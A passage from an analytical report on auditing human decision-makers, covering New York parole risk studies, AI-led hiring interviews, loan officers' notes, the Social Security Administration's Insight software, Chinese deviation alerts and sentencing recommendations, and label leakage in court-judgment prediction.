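Random assignment offers another way to study people at the margin. The lenient officer approved 200 more applicants than the strict one and had 32 more defaults, which implies that 16 percent of the extra borrowers defaulted. An auditor could calculate this figure separately for each group. However, it describes the extra borrowers only if the lenient officer would have approved everyone the strict officer did. Pattern noise breaks this assumption because the strict officer may approve some applicants whom the lenient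 one would refuse. The difference of 32 defaults then reflects both those applicants and the ones only the lenient officer would approve.

Even a real gap at the margin doesn't show that the lender considered race. As Laqueur and Copus note, the lender may have relied on something else that differs between the groups.

### Parole decisions in New York

In 2011, New York's legislature told the state parole board to focus its decisions on rehabilitation and the risk of reoffending. Laqueur and Copus tested how closely the board's releases from 2012 to 2015 followed risk. They used machine learning but not a language model. Their inputs were 91 facts from official databases, such as age, sentence and previous arrests, but nothing from the hearings.

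One study trained a combination of statistical models on 4,168 men whom a parole board had released, to predict whether each would be arrested within three years. On men left out of the training, the predictions had an AUC of 0.79 for any arrest and 0.72 for a violent felony arrest, where 0.5 is random guessing. The models then predicted the risk for men the board had refused. The two groups had similar predicted risks, with many low-risk men refused and many high-risk men released.

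Either the board was paying little attention to risk or it knew things about the men it refused that weren't in the databases. The data did not identify the commissioners, so Laqueur and Copus couldn't compare lenient and strict ones and used three other checks.

The first check used 3,642 people who had a second hearing after a refusal. If the board had seen something damning that was missing from the data, a model of its decisions should have overestimated their chances of parole at that hearing. The model gave them a 20 percent chance on average, and 24 percent were granted parole. But people can change in the two years between hearings, and this check concerns the board's decisions, not reoffending.

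The second and most direct check followed 6,784 men whom the board had refused to release and who later left prison when their sentences ended, typically about nine months after their last hearing. The model predicted their overall arrest rate well but underestimated violence, predicting 9 percent when the true figure was 11.7 percent. Men with a maximum sentence of life can't be released this way, so the check leaves out most people convicted of murder.

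The third check used a change in the board's release rate, which rose from an average of 20 percent to 31 percent in 2017 after bad publicity and the appointment of six new commissioners. About 35 percent of those released that year would probably have stayed in prison under the old standard. The model predicted that 15 percent of everyone released would be arrested within a year, and 17.6 percent were. If the additional releases caused the whole 2.6-point error, their arrest rate was about 7.4 percentage points (2.6 ÷ 0.35) above the prediction, or about 50 percent higher than predicted. The model correctly predicted that 3 percent would be arrested for violent felonies.

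Because the checks showed errors of up to about 50 percent, Laqueur and Copus also calculated their results assuming that the refused men's true risk was twice the predicted risk. The table compares the board's 2015 record with what it could have achieved by releasing the men with the lowest predicted risk.

| | Actual | If the predictions are right | If the refused men's risk is double |
|---|---|---|---|
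| Release rate, with arrest rates no higher | 20% | 80% | 49% |
| Any arrest within three years, with the same release rate | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Violent felony arrest within three years, with the same release rate | 6% | 2% | 3% |

The board could also have released Black, Hispanic and white men at equal rates and kept almost all of these gains. The evidence that the board's decisions did not follow risk closely is strong, because the conclusions would hold even with an error twice as large as any the checks found. The exact figures are less certain, particularly for men serving life sentences.

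Later outcomes alone can't show whether the board was wrong, because New York law also bars it from releasing someone if doing so would make the crime seem so minor that it undermined respect for the law. Laqueur and Copus accept that they are therefore evaluating the law as well as the board. The same difficulty arises with the bank that wants to support market traders, but the board's other goal is written into the statute.

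Researchers used an outcome test to look for a parole board's motives. Among people released after a conviction for second-degree murder, about 1 percent were later arrested for a violent offence, compared with almost 12 percent after third-degree burglary. They suggest that the board was punishing serious crimes or protecting itself from political backlash. Infra-marginality makes this less clear, since people who have served decades for murder are mostly low risk and would have a low arrest rate under any release standard. The data also imply that the board granted parole in roughly 25 percent of hearings for people convicted of murder and 19 percent of other hearings. A board concerned only with risk would probably have favoured people convicted of murder by a much wider margin.

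A language model could improve this audit by reading the hearing transcripts. Researchers at the Vera Institute of Justice read 168 transcripts of hearings where release was refused and reported that most of the candidates had low official risk scores and full release plans. Extracting such facts from every hearing would give the auditor more of the information the commissioners had, but it would not show how people still in prison would have behaved if released.

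### Recruiters and interviews led by AI

Hiring has the same gap, because an employer never sees how the people it rejected would have done the job. The largest study to combine interview transcripts, human decisions and later results is an experiment at PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) randomly assigned 67,056 applications for customer service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions, using the interview and a standardised test. The table gives the results as a percentage of all applicants assigned to each kind of interview.

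| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

Of the people who accepted an offer after an AI-led interview, 60 percent were still employed after a month, compared with 57 percent after a human-led one. This suggests that recruiters did not simply lower their standards after AI-led interviews, since more of the people they hired would then probably have dropped out. A later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), also reports that workers hired after AI-led interviews were no less productive. But a month is a short test of a hiring decision, and no one knows how the roughly 90 percent of applicants without an offer would have performed.

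Jabarian and Henkel used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model, to classify the interview transcripts and find out what had changed. On average, the AI interviewer covered 6.8 of 14 possible topics, while human recruiters covered 5.5. Among human-led interviews, those the model classified as comprehensive were 34 percentage points more likely to lead to an offer, or about 10 points after controlling for test scores and other factors. Some of this association may arise because recruiters who have already decided against an applicant have little reason to finish their questions.

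According to the 2026 version, AI interviewers achieve "controlled variance", meaning that their interviews are more consistent but still respond to the individual applicant. This finding concerns how the firm collected information, and it doesn't show whether recruiters judged the same information consistently. The experiment did not compare two recruiters' verdicts on the same interview, because each recruiter reviewed only their own human-led interviews and the firm assigned each AI-led interview to one recruiter.

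Recruiters' offer rates varied widely. Among 61 recruiters with enough cases of both kinds, those who made offers more often after human-led interviews also tended to do so after AI-led ones, with a correlation of 0.87. This could be level noise, but the recruiters dealt with different regions and vacancies. The correlation was only 0.47 among remote applicants, so part of the overall figure probably reflects the difference between remote and walk-in applicants.

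The firm assigns applicants to recruiters in rotation, so it could apply Hong's chance test to its existing data to compare recruiters within the same site and week. The AI-led interviews would also suit a noise audit, in which several recruiters judge the same recording. The usual objection, that the interviewer saw more than the other judges, would not apply because an AI ran the interview.

Other hiring studies cover only parts of this design. In *Towards Smarter Hiring* (2025), GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored interview transcripts for qualities such as fluency and relevance, and their scores were close to the average of three human evaluators. Such scores are useful for checking a recruiter's ratings, but the study doesn't show whether the models' or the evaluators' scores predict good work. A model's scores may also be biased, as when GPT-4o rated Indian transcripts below British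 ones in *Invisible Filters* (2025).

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, describes an audit by Galdón-Clavell of about 497,000 records from a public employment service. Overall results looked equal between groups, but there were disparities by salary, by age and for people who belonged to more than one group. The service's selection process was partly automated, so these disparities can't be attributed to its staff alone.

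### What loan officers write down

*Making Sense of Soft Information* (Campbell, Loumioti and Wittenberg-Moerman, 2018) analysed the internal notes of a large American credit union. The credit union's guidelines recommended refusing applicants for reasons such as a credit score below 620, but loan officers could override the guidelines if they knew something about the borrower that the numbers didn't reflect.

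The researchers used word counts rather than a language model. They took everything staff had written about a borrower in the 45 days before the loan and measured the share of words that were about the borrower's life, such as "family" and "job", or that signalled an opinion, such as "I think". Borrowers with a higher share were generally less likely to default, which suggests that knowing them personally helped.

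The benefit disappeared when officers were likely to be distracted. On busy days, a typical increase in the share (one standard deviation) was associated with a write-off rate about 10 percent above average, which would mean 2.2 percent of loans if the average were 2 percent. Lending based on personal information also had worse results just before weekends, when the officer had once worked in sales, and when officer and borrower were both men. Credit scores and other numbers showed no such pattern.

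This looks like occasion noise with a measurable cost. Different kinds of borrowers may come in on busy days, so Campbell and colleagues repeated the analysis on a much smaller set of loans from a call centre, where applications reached officers at random. The results mostly held. They still saw outcomes only for loans the credit union made, so the analysis misses good borrowers refused on a busy Friday. Word counts are also a crude measure. An officer who thinks a borrower's family will help may use the same words as one who thinks the family will be a burden, and a language model could tell the two opinions apart.

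*Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction* (Wu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes using a language model on loan officers' written assessments, though to predict defaults rather than audit the officers. The researchers gave the February 2023 version of ChatGPT the assessments of 2,460 small-business loans that a Chinese bank had made in 2008 and 2009, and asked it to list the reasons each borrower might repay or default. Adding these lists to the bank's standard data usually improved predictions more than adding the original text did. But only 60 borrowers defaulted, about 18 in the test set, so a few cases could change the result.

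The loan officers wrote less about borrowers who later defaulted than about the others, averaging 164 words compared with 210, while ChatGPT wrote more about them, averaging 406 words compared with 354. An officer may have less to say when a borrower reveals little. An auditor could therefore find short files worth rechecking, although the data cover only approved loans, and refusals might look quite different.

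It is hard to tell from the notes alone whether an officer who overrides a recommendation is using good information or acting on a whim. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses profits to study overrides at a Chinese lender, where officers see an AI model's recommendation before deciding on an application. The officers added more to profits where decisions drew on more personal information, and less where their own interests were likely to conflict with the lender's. An audit that treated every override as an error would have marked some of the officers' most useful decisions as mistakes.

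### Models that act as lenders

Many papers on language models and credit do not examine human decisions. *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026) uses a model to predict whether borrowers on the lending platform LendingClub will repay, and *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) compares several models' predictions with those of a standard machine learning method. These studies show how well a model might do a loan officer's job, but they can't show whether actual loan officers are consistent. They also have the selective labels problem because they use loans that were funded.

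In *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age*, Cong, Guo and colleagues (2024) came closer to an audit. They trained models built on BERT, an early Google language model, to imitate lenders on an online credit platform, and corrected for selective labels. But they studied how the quality of an applicant's writing affects lenders, not whether lenders treat similar applicants alike. They also found that ChatGPT makes loan applications noticeably better written, so an auditor comparing applications from before and after its release may mistake its effect on the writing for an improvement in the borrowers.

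No published study appears to have used a language model to audit an employer's or a lender's own decisions for inconsistency, probably mainly because the records are hard to obtain. California's parole transcripts are public, but interview recordings and loan files are private and contain a lot of personal data. Jabarian and Henkel worked under a data-use agreement with the recruitment firm, where Jabarian later took an unpaid advisory post, and the lending studies relied on a credit union's internal system or a bank's own files. An institution that shares its records also risks giving rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination claim. Some employers and lenders may already run such audits privately, but they have little incentive to publish the results.

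## Checking draft decisions before they are issued

All the audits described so far examine decisions already made, so correcting a mistake takes an appeal, a new hearing or another application. An institution can also check a draft while the decision-maker can still change it. Software called Insight checks draft decisions on American disability benefits for contradictions and breaches of policy. Chinese courts use software that alerts a judge when a draft judgment departs from the results of similar cases.

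### Disability hearings in the United States

The Social Security Administration (SSA) receives about 2.2 million claims for disability benefits a year. State offices decide them first. After two refusals, a claimant can ask for a hearing before one of about 1,500 administrative law judges. The claimant can then appeal to the agency's Appeals Council, which may send the case back to the judge. According to the National Academy of Social Insurance's *Phase One Report* (2025), judges' grant rates ranged from 10 to 90 percent for many years. The rates have since become more consistent, but differences remain.

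A judge has to answer up to five questions in a fixed order. Is the claimant doing substantial paid work? Do they have a severe and lasting impairment? Is it as serious as those on an official list? If not, could they still do a previous job? Could they do any other job? Before answering the last two questions, the judge has to decide what the claimant can still do despite the impairment, such as how long they can stand. The judge usually gives instructions to a decision writer, who drafts the decision from a template and hands it back for review.

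### How Insight checks a draft

*Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes how Insight works. When a member of staff clicks a button, the software extracts the findings and reasons from the text of the decision. It retrieves data about the claimant from the agency's case system, such as their date of birth and earlier claims. It then uses fixed rules and statistical classifiers to look for about 30 kinds of quality issue.

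Suppose a draft relies on a regulation for claimants aged 55 and over, but the case system shows that the claimant is 53. Insight can catch this with a fixed rule that compares the two numbers, but only because it has access to the case system as well as the draft. It is harder to check whether a draft explains why the judge rejected a doctor's opinion, because writers can phrase the explanation in many ways. A classifier suits this kind of problem because it can learn from examples that experts have labelled.

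The screen lists possible problems, with links to the relevant policies. It also shows facts that staff would otherwise have to work out, such as the claimant's age at the start and end of the period in question. Insight doesn't decide any part of the case or propose a correction, and the interface reminds staff to treat its output as a starting point.

Extracting the findings is much easier here than in the California parole transcripts, where a job offer might be anywhere in 20,000 words of conversation. The agency's templates have a heading for each of the five questions, in order, so the software can find each answer by its heading. The Appeals Council had also spent years turning its policies into a decision tree covering about 2,000 types of decision. Many of Insight's flags used fairly simple machine learning when Glaze and colleagues described it, and a current language model could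 probably find contradictions in looser prose.

Insight's main limitation is that it checks the decision but not the medical evidence, which can exceed 1,000 pages for one claimant. Suppose one judge finds that a claimant can stand for six hours a day and refuses benefits, while another reads the same file, finds that the claimant can stand for only two hours, and grants them. If each decision is consistent with its own finding, Insight flags neither. The software can therefore remove many errors of reasoning, but it does not resolve disagreements about the facts, which probably cause much of the noise.

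### What the agency's studies found

Staff in the office that supports the Appeals Council developed Insight and began a pilot in January 2017, in which 46 analysts used it on 660 decisions. The office offered it to all its analysts that August and then studied about 50,000 cases from the first five months. An analyst in this office reviews a judge's decision and recommends what to do with it, and a more senior adjudicator accepts or returns the analyst's work. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019) reports the results.

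| | Insight users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Errors recorded per case | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Cases returned to the analyst for more work | 12.6% | 21.5% |

Users also took 4.7 days less per case on average, after the office had filtered out some common causes of delay.

These differences are large, but analysts chose whether to use Insight, and did so in 55 to 60 percent of cases. If careful analysts used it more often, cases where it was used would have been returned less often even if it had no effect. The table shows how large a difference this could produce, using 10,000 hypothetical cases. Careful analysts handle half of the cases and have 8 percent of them returned, while other analysts handle the rest and have 25 percent returned. The careful analysts use Insight in 80 percent of their cases and the others in 30 percent, but it doesn't change either group's return rate.

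| | Cases with Insight | Returned | Cases without Insight | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful analysts | 4,000 | 320 | 1,000 | 80 |
| Other analysts | 1,500 | 375 | 3,500 | 875 |
| Total | 5,500 | 695 (12.6%) | 4,500 | 955 (21.2%) |

Software that did nothing would therefore have produced almost exactly the agency's result. The real analysts may not have differed this much, and Insight may well have helped. But to tell whether the result came from the software or from differences between analysts, the study would have needed to compare each analyst's cases before and after the release, or give the software to analysts at random.

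Insight didn't work on dismissals or on decisions that granted only part of a claim. If the study counted those among the non-users' cases, the type of case may also explain some of the difference between users and non-users.

A second study checked two of Insight's roughly 30 flags and found that they were correct more than 86 percent of the time. That is far better than the searches for unusual parole hearings, partly because Insight looks for errors that the agency has already defined. The study's figure doesn't cover the other flags or measure how many errors Insight missed.

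### The inspector general's criticisms

The agency brought Insight to its hearing offices in stages, starting with five sites in September 2017 and reaching every office a year later. It could have used this staggered introduction to test whether the Appeals Council began sending back fewer decisions from the first five sites than from offices that didn't have the software yet. Instead it tracked how often staff used Insight (6,636 times from April to August 2018) and which flags came up most. As a result, the inspector general couldn't tell whether Insight had improved decisions, although the agency had spent over $3.4 million on it.

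The appeals office had stopped tracking results as well. Its reports needed manual updates, and nobody had made them since the first five months.

The inspector general also questioned who had to use the software. It was voluntary for appeals staff, but decision writers in the hearing offices had to run it on every decision that granted a claim in full. The agency planned to extend this requirement to refusals later. Checking grants makes sense because successful claimants won't appeal, and the agency reviewed only 1.6 percent of such decisions in 2014 and 2015. But while the requirement covered only grants, a badly reasoned refusal could be issued without being checked by the software.

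The most serious criticism was that the department in charge of disability policy had never reviewed Insight's flags. A flag that misstates a policy pushes every writer towards the same mistake, whereas a person who misunderstands the policy makes mistakes only in their own cases. In sentencing terms, the software would be replacing noise with bias. One user told the inspector general that Insight had flagged the description of a claimant's remaining abilities even though the draft followed the appeals office's own advice.

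That user was responding to a survey of 633 staff, of whom 302 replied. Among the 274 who had used Insight, 74 percent found the flags useful and 80 percent found them accurate, but 71 commented that flags were inaccurate or needed improving, and 49 that the flags didn't matter to their review. Another user had found several legal errors in a decision that Insight passed. The agency accepted all three of the inspector general's recommendations, which were to measure whether Insight was meeting its goals, to decide whether appeals analysts should have to use it, and to have the policy department review the flags.

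### Insight in 2025 and 2026

In 2022, Glaze and colleagues described formal evaluations of Insight's effect on accuracy as still limited. In August 2024, Senators Wyden and Crapo asked the agency how it measured the success of such systems and under what circumstances it would stop using them. The National Academy of Social Insurance's April 2025 report describes Insight as in use at both hearings and the Appeals Council. It also quotes the agency's instruction that users hold "the ultimate responsibility" for the accuracy of anything they take from the software.

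The agency has since been working on similar checks for earlier stages of a claim. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing* lists an active project to flag possible problems in the reasons for a decision and give adjudicators feedback as they work. The project began in October 2024 with almost $2 million. The Social Security Administration's current web page on AI, *Super intelligence at Social Security*, links to a list of the agency's systems but doesn't mention Insight by name.

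### Similar cases and deviation alerts in China

Insight checks a decision against rules and against the decision's own reasoning. The Chinese systems also check the decision's result. Luo's 2026 essay *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, based on fieldwork and official documents, describes how two of these systems work together.

Before ruling, a judge has to search for similar cases, which an algorithm selects. If the draft judgment diverges from earlier rulings or administrative guidelines, the system warns the judge, and some platforms also propose a correction. The judge must then either revise the draft to match or justify the departure to the court's leadership before going ahead.

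The official justification for these systems is that Chinese courts handle millions of cases a year and the public wants faster, fairer judgments. The complaint about unfairness has some basis. Wang and colleagues give the example of two people who stole phones of the same value and got six and nine months in prison. An alert could catch such a gap while there was still time to correct it. It also gives the judge a chance to explain a difference that the software doesn't account for.

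Luo thinks the duty to justify creates a presumption against independent reasoning. He argues that judges start from the recommended outcome and then look for precedents to support it. He also objects that court authorities, rather than the law, often define which cases count as similar. The definition matters because two sensible definitions can flag different decisions. In a court whose leaders answer to the Communist Party, choosing the definition also lets those leaders steer routine judgments without issuing instructions. One provincial high court described the change as moving "from person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person".

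This is strong evidence about how the alerts work and how some courts see them, but weaker evidence about their effects. Luo gives no figures for how often alerts appear, how many judges change their drafts in response, or how many of those changes make the judgment worse.

### When conformity makes decisions more accurate

Deviation alerts can become stricter even without political pressure. Suppose prison sentences for one type of theft average 9 months with a standard deviation of 3, and the system alerts a judge whose draft is more than two standard deviations from the average, so below 3 months or above 15. To avoid alerts, judges start moving every sentence halfway towards the average, and the standard deviation falls to 1.5 months. Once the new sentences replace the old ones in the database, the system flags drafts below 6 months or above 12, and a draft of 13 months that used to pass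 now needs a justification.

Whether the new sentences are more accurate depends on why the old ones varied. Part of the variation was noise, but part may have been a proper response to facts that the similar-case search didn't capture. Suppose the judges are right on average, and their noise is unrelated to the proper differences between cases. The table shows two of the many ways the total variance of 9 could then divide between noise and proper differences.

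| Variance due to proper differences | Variance due to noise | Mean squared error before | Mean squared error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 2.25 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 2.25 |

Before the change, noise is the only source of error. Moving every sentence halfway to the average halves each noisy error, but it also halves each proper difference, and the missing half becomes a new error. Halving a quantity divides its variance by four, so the mean squared error is now (1 + 8) ÷ 4 = 2.25 in both courts, down from 8 in the first and up from 1 in the second. In general, moving halfway helps only if the variance due to proper differences is less than three times the variance due to noise.

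The standard deviation of sentences falls from 3 months to 1.5 in both kinds of court, so the sentences alone aren't enough to tell which kind this is. More uniform sentences after a court introduces alerts show that judges responded to the alerts, but the court still needs an independent review of some cases to learn whether their decisions improved.

### Sentencing recommendations in Shanghai

Shanghai's "206" system gives its advice before anyone has drafted anything. *When Algorithms Meet Justice*, a January 2026 article by Wu and Lin, describes how prosecutors use it. A prosecutor enters the details of a case, and the system recommends similar cases and a sentence, based on past verdicts and more than 50 factors, such as whether the suspect has a job and whether the victim has forgiven them. The prosecutor then recommends a sentence to the judge. Prosecutors may also show the system's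 predicted sentence to a defendant while negotiating a guilty plea. In 87 percent of criminal cases in China, the defendant pleads guilty in return for leniency.

Using data from Shanghai's prosecution service, Wu and Lin found that judges accepted 75.8 percent of the recommendations that prosecutors made with AI support, compared with 65.6 percent of those made without it. Cases with AI support also took 23 percent less time.

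The difference in acceptance could have several causes. The recommendations may have been better. Prosecutors may have used the system mostly in simple cases, where judges would have agreed anyway. The system also assists judges, so a judge who sees the same figure as the prosecutor may accept it for that reason. In that case, the higher acceptance rate would reflect the software's influence on both the prosecutor and the judge, and the judge's agreement would be a weaker check on the prosecutor than before.

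Wu and Lin's fieldwork suggests that the system's recommended sentence strongly influences prosecutors. They describe an anchoring effect, in which the first number someone sees pulls their own estimate towards it. Prosecutors who had seen the recommendation found it very hard to depart from it, even when the facts might have justified a different sentence. The system also made it easier to avoid blame, since a prosecutor, a judge and a software developer could each point to the others after a mistake. Defence lawyers have no access to the system and often don't know that a prosecutor has used it, so they would struggle to argue that the number is wrong.

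Wu and Lin suggest making judges form an opinion of their own before they consult the system. If the court also recorded that opinion, it could measure the anchoring:

pull = (final sentence − first opinion) ÷ (recommendation − first opinion)

Suppose a judge first thinks 24 months is right, sees a recommendation of 36 and settles on 33. The pull is (33 − 24) ÷ (36 − 24) = 0.75, which means the judge moved three quarters of the way to the recommendation. A pull near 1 in nearly every case would suggest that judges were copying the system, while a pull that was high in ordinary cases and low in unusual ones would suggest that they were using it sensibly. Because the software hasn't influenced the first opinions, an institution that adopts a recommendation system also needs them to measure how much its decision-makers disagree.

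Glaze and colleagues describe another Social Security Administration project, in which a model estimated the probability that each waiting claimant would win benefits, so that staff could hear the strongest claims sooner. The agency didn't show the probabilities to the people deciding the claims, in case they prejudiced the result. In a related trial, it gave appeals staff batches of similar cases to work through together, without telling them what the outcomes should be. This seemed to save time and reduce the number of cases that needed reworking. Batching is much less intrusive than an alert, though it does little when two people read the same batch differently.

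### How people respond to being checked

Sport provides some of the clearest evidence of how people change when a machine can overrule them, because cameras record the right answer. *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) studied tennis umpires before and after top tournaments introduced Hawk-Eye, a camera system that players can use to challenge a call. The umpires made fewer mistakes overall after Hawk-Eye arrived. They also began calling more balls in, which reduced wrong "out" calls but increased wrong "in" calls. The researchers attribute this shift to the discomfort of being overruled, which seems to be worse for a wrong "out" call because it stops a rally that should have continued.

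Umpires worked hardest to avoid the more embarrassing error. A deviation alert in a court is even more one-sided, because it can catch a sentence that departs from similar cases without good reason but not one that should have departed and didn't. If judges respond as the umpires did, they will make fewer unjustified departures but will more often fail to depart when they should, and the court's statistics will show only the improvement.

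Telling people about a pattern in their decisions, without checking each one, can also work. *Revealing Stereotypes* (2024), by Alesina, Carlana and colleagues, studied teachers in Italy, who gave immigrant pupils lower grades than native pupils of similar ability. A test measured each teacher's stereotypes by how quickly they associated immigrants with good or bad words. Teachers who learned their result before grading gave immigrants grades closer to those of native pupils. In a second experiment, the teachers with the strongest stereotypes responded to learning their own result but not to a general message about bias.

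*Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* (2018), by Pope, Price and Wolfers, found that racial bias in the foul calls of American professional basketball referees disappeared after newspapers reported on it in May 2007. This was not an experiment, so the league could have changed something else at the same time, but Pope and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the referees became aware of the bias and adjusted.

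Both findings support giving decision-makers the results of an audit. However, a teacher might respond by raising every immigrant pupil's grade a little, which would close the average gap without making any particular grade more accurate. An institution can check for this by having someone re-mark a sample of essays without the pupils' names.

### Who receives the flag

A flag can go to the person who made the decision, their superior or an independent reviewer. Insight allows a partial comparison because decision writers receive flags on their own drafts, while appeals analysts receive them on a judge's finished decision. In the inspector general's survey, 75 of the 204 appeals users felt that Insight made them faster and 15 felt that it made them slower. Among the 70 hearing-office users, only seven felt faster and 16 felt slower. A flag gives a reviewer something to investigate, but a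 writer who has just finished a draft usually has to rewrite part of it. One user complained about this and suggested that the feedback came too late.

A writer under pressure to finish cases therefore has a reason to ignore flags that nobody else will see. Sending the flags to a superior removes that option, and it is the only one of these arrangements likely to work on a judge who departs from the rules on purpose. This matters less when mistakes are unintentional, and the appeals office found that nearly all the errors in disability decisions were. Adjudicators had adopted shortcuts whose results usually matched policy but sometimes didn't. People who make that kind of mistake have little reason to hide it, so a private flag before the decision goes out should be enough for most of them.

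Involving a superior has the disadvantage Luo describes, that judges must explain themselves only when they depart from the norm. False alarms make this worse. In the earlier example, only 160 of the 650 flags were real anomalies, so judges would have to defend 490 ordinary decisions to their superiors. Some would change a sound draft to avoid the trouble, and if the court keeps only the final version, auditors will be unable to distinguish these changes from corrected mistakes. Keeping the first draft and the judge's reason for changing it would solve this.

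The content of a flag matters as much as who receives it. If Insight flags a draft for applying a regulation for people over 55 to a claimant of 53, a supervisor can check this quickly, and the judge loses no legitimate discretion by correcting it. A report that a sentence is four months longer than usual doesn't identify an error. Sending it to someone who controls the judge's career pressures the judge to change the sentence, so a private notice to the judge or an independent review seems safer.

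The Social Security Administration already uses some of its other models to pick out the grants and refusals most likely to be wrong and refer them for an independent quality check (Social Security Administration, 2024). The reviewer can then examine the whole file, which Insight doesn't do, and the decision-maker is asked to defend the decision only if the reviewer finds a problem.

However, private flags may not stay private. The catalogue entry for the Social Security Administration's *INSIGHT* data describes other uses for the information the software extracts from decisions, including fraud detection and workload analysis. Staff who suspect that managers are counting their flags may start writing drafts to satisfy the software. Glaze and colleagues suggest that managers who collect data on how staff work could promise not to use it in performance evaluations.

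None of these studies directly compared the effects of sending flags to different people. An agency could do so by randomly assigning flagged drafts to three groups, with the flag going to the writer alone, to the writer and a supervisor, or to nobody until after the decision. A panel that didn't know which group each draft was in would then read the first and final versions, along with those of some unflagged drafts. The panel would need to count the good decisions that people abandoned as well as the errors they corrected.

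## What the record gives away and what it leaves out

Label leakage occurs when information about a decision reaches a model that is supposed to judge the case without it. This is hard to prevent when a model reads an institution's records, because the people who wrote them usually knew the decision. The record may state the decision, the decision may have influenced how the writer described the facts, or the model may have seen it during training.

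When researchers test how well a model predicts decisions, label leakage makes the model look better than it is. In an audit, leakage hides inconsistency. If the record reveals the decision, the model's output will tend to match it, and the audit flags only cases where the two differ.

### Two identical files

Suppose two parole candidates have identical records. Each has served 22 years and has a moderate risk rating, a disciplinary write-up from six years ago and a job offer from a relative. One commissioner grants the first candidate parole, citing six years of good conduct and the job. Another denies the second, citing the write-up and doubting that the job will last. Each commissioner's reasons would apply equally well to the other candidate. The table shows what an auditing model might conclude from three versions of the record.

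| What the model reads | Candidate granted parole | Candidate refused parole | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole record, including the decision | Well reasoned | Well reasoned | None |
| The facts as each commissioner summed them up | 80% chance of parole | 30% chance of parole | None |
| The facts as they stood before the hearing | 65% chance of parole | 65% chance of parole | The refusal |

In the first row, the model agrees with whichever decision it is shown. The summaries in the second row leave out the decision, but one emphasizes good conduct and the other emphasizes the write-up, so the model predicts both results correctly. The model treats the files as identical only in the third row, where it flags the refusal. This doesn't prove the refusal was the mistake, because the model would have flagged the grant instead if it had given both candidates a 40 percent chance.

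If an auditor has to show the model the decision, perhaps to check the reasoning behind it, they can measure the model's deference by also showing it each file with the opposite decision and reasons to match. If the model approves the real decision in 90 of 100 files and the reversed one in 80, it must have approved both in at least 70. Some of those files may be close cases where either decision is acceptable, so the test works best on files with an obvious answer.

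### Predicting the European Court of Human Rights

The best-known dispute about label leakage concerns the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues, 2016) used 584 of the court's judgments, half of which had found a violation. Its models predicted the outcome from counts of short word sequences, with an average accuracy of 79 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The section on the facts was the most useful part of the text for prediction.

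Aletras and colleagues had no access to the original applications, so they used the published judgments as a stand-in, which they admitted was sometimes "crude". They removed the section announcing the outcome but acknowledged that the court might still have written the facts to suit its conclusion. They thought this risk was limited because the court takes most facts from national courts, has to appear neutral, and usually deals with parties who no longer dispute what happened.

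In 2021, Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues reported in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* that the text used in the earlier study still contained arguments by the court that referred to the outcome. They also tested whether the facts sections could stand in for documents written before the decision. The court sends some complaints to the government concerned, often years before it rules, with a summary of the applicant's account and some questions. Medvedeva and colleagues trained and tested models on these summaries, then on the facts sections of the final judgments in the same cases. The table gives the results for H-BERT, a version of Google's BERT for longer documents. Each score is the average of the F1 scores for violations and non-violations.

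| Year of the test cases | Facts from the final judgment | Early summary |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| 2017 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 2018 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 2019 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| 2020 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

The final judgments were much easier to predict from in every year except 2020, which Medvedeva and colleagues could not explain.

*Legal Judgment Prediction* (Medvedeva and McBride, 2023) argues that most research in this field doesn't forecast judgments. Of the 171 papers it reviewed, only 12 clearly used data that would have been available before the judgment. Those 12 reported accuracies of roughly 56 to 79 percent, while papers using finished judgments have reported as much as 99 percent. *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols, 2022) had already suggested that researchers distinguish between identifying an outcome stated in a text,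 sorting finished judgments by outcome, and forecasting a decision from earlier documents.

Rehaag's study of Canadian stay applications had to identify outcomes, so it depended on the dockets recording them. But a second reading of a case must use only information that was available before the decision, as a forecast would.

Part of the fall from 0.92 to 0.64 may come from losing facts that a fair reader would need, rather than from reduced leakage. The early summaries give only the applicant's side, while the final judgments also include the government's. The judgments' extra length was not the reason, because a simpler model did about as well as before when Medvedeva and colleagues shortened the facts sections to the length of the summaries. But the shortened text could still contain both sides, so this test does not rule out the missing facts as a cause.

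### Giveaway phrases

In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) looked for wording in case texts that reveals the outcome. They used 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. Their models read a short description of each claim and a summary of the facts, written by a language model with instructions to leave out the outcome. Even so, at least one of two legal reviewers found signs of the outcome in about a quarter of the test claims.

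The best simple model used 5,000 three-word phrases. Watson and colleagues had a language model pick out 200 of them that seemed to reveal the outcome, such as "claimant failed to", and tested what happened without them.

| Phrases available to the model | F1 (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| All 5,000 | 62.3 |
| Only the 200 giveaways | 56.1 |
| All in training, but no giveaways in the test | 60.9 |
| No giveaways in training or the test | 61.6 |

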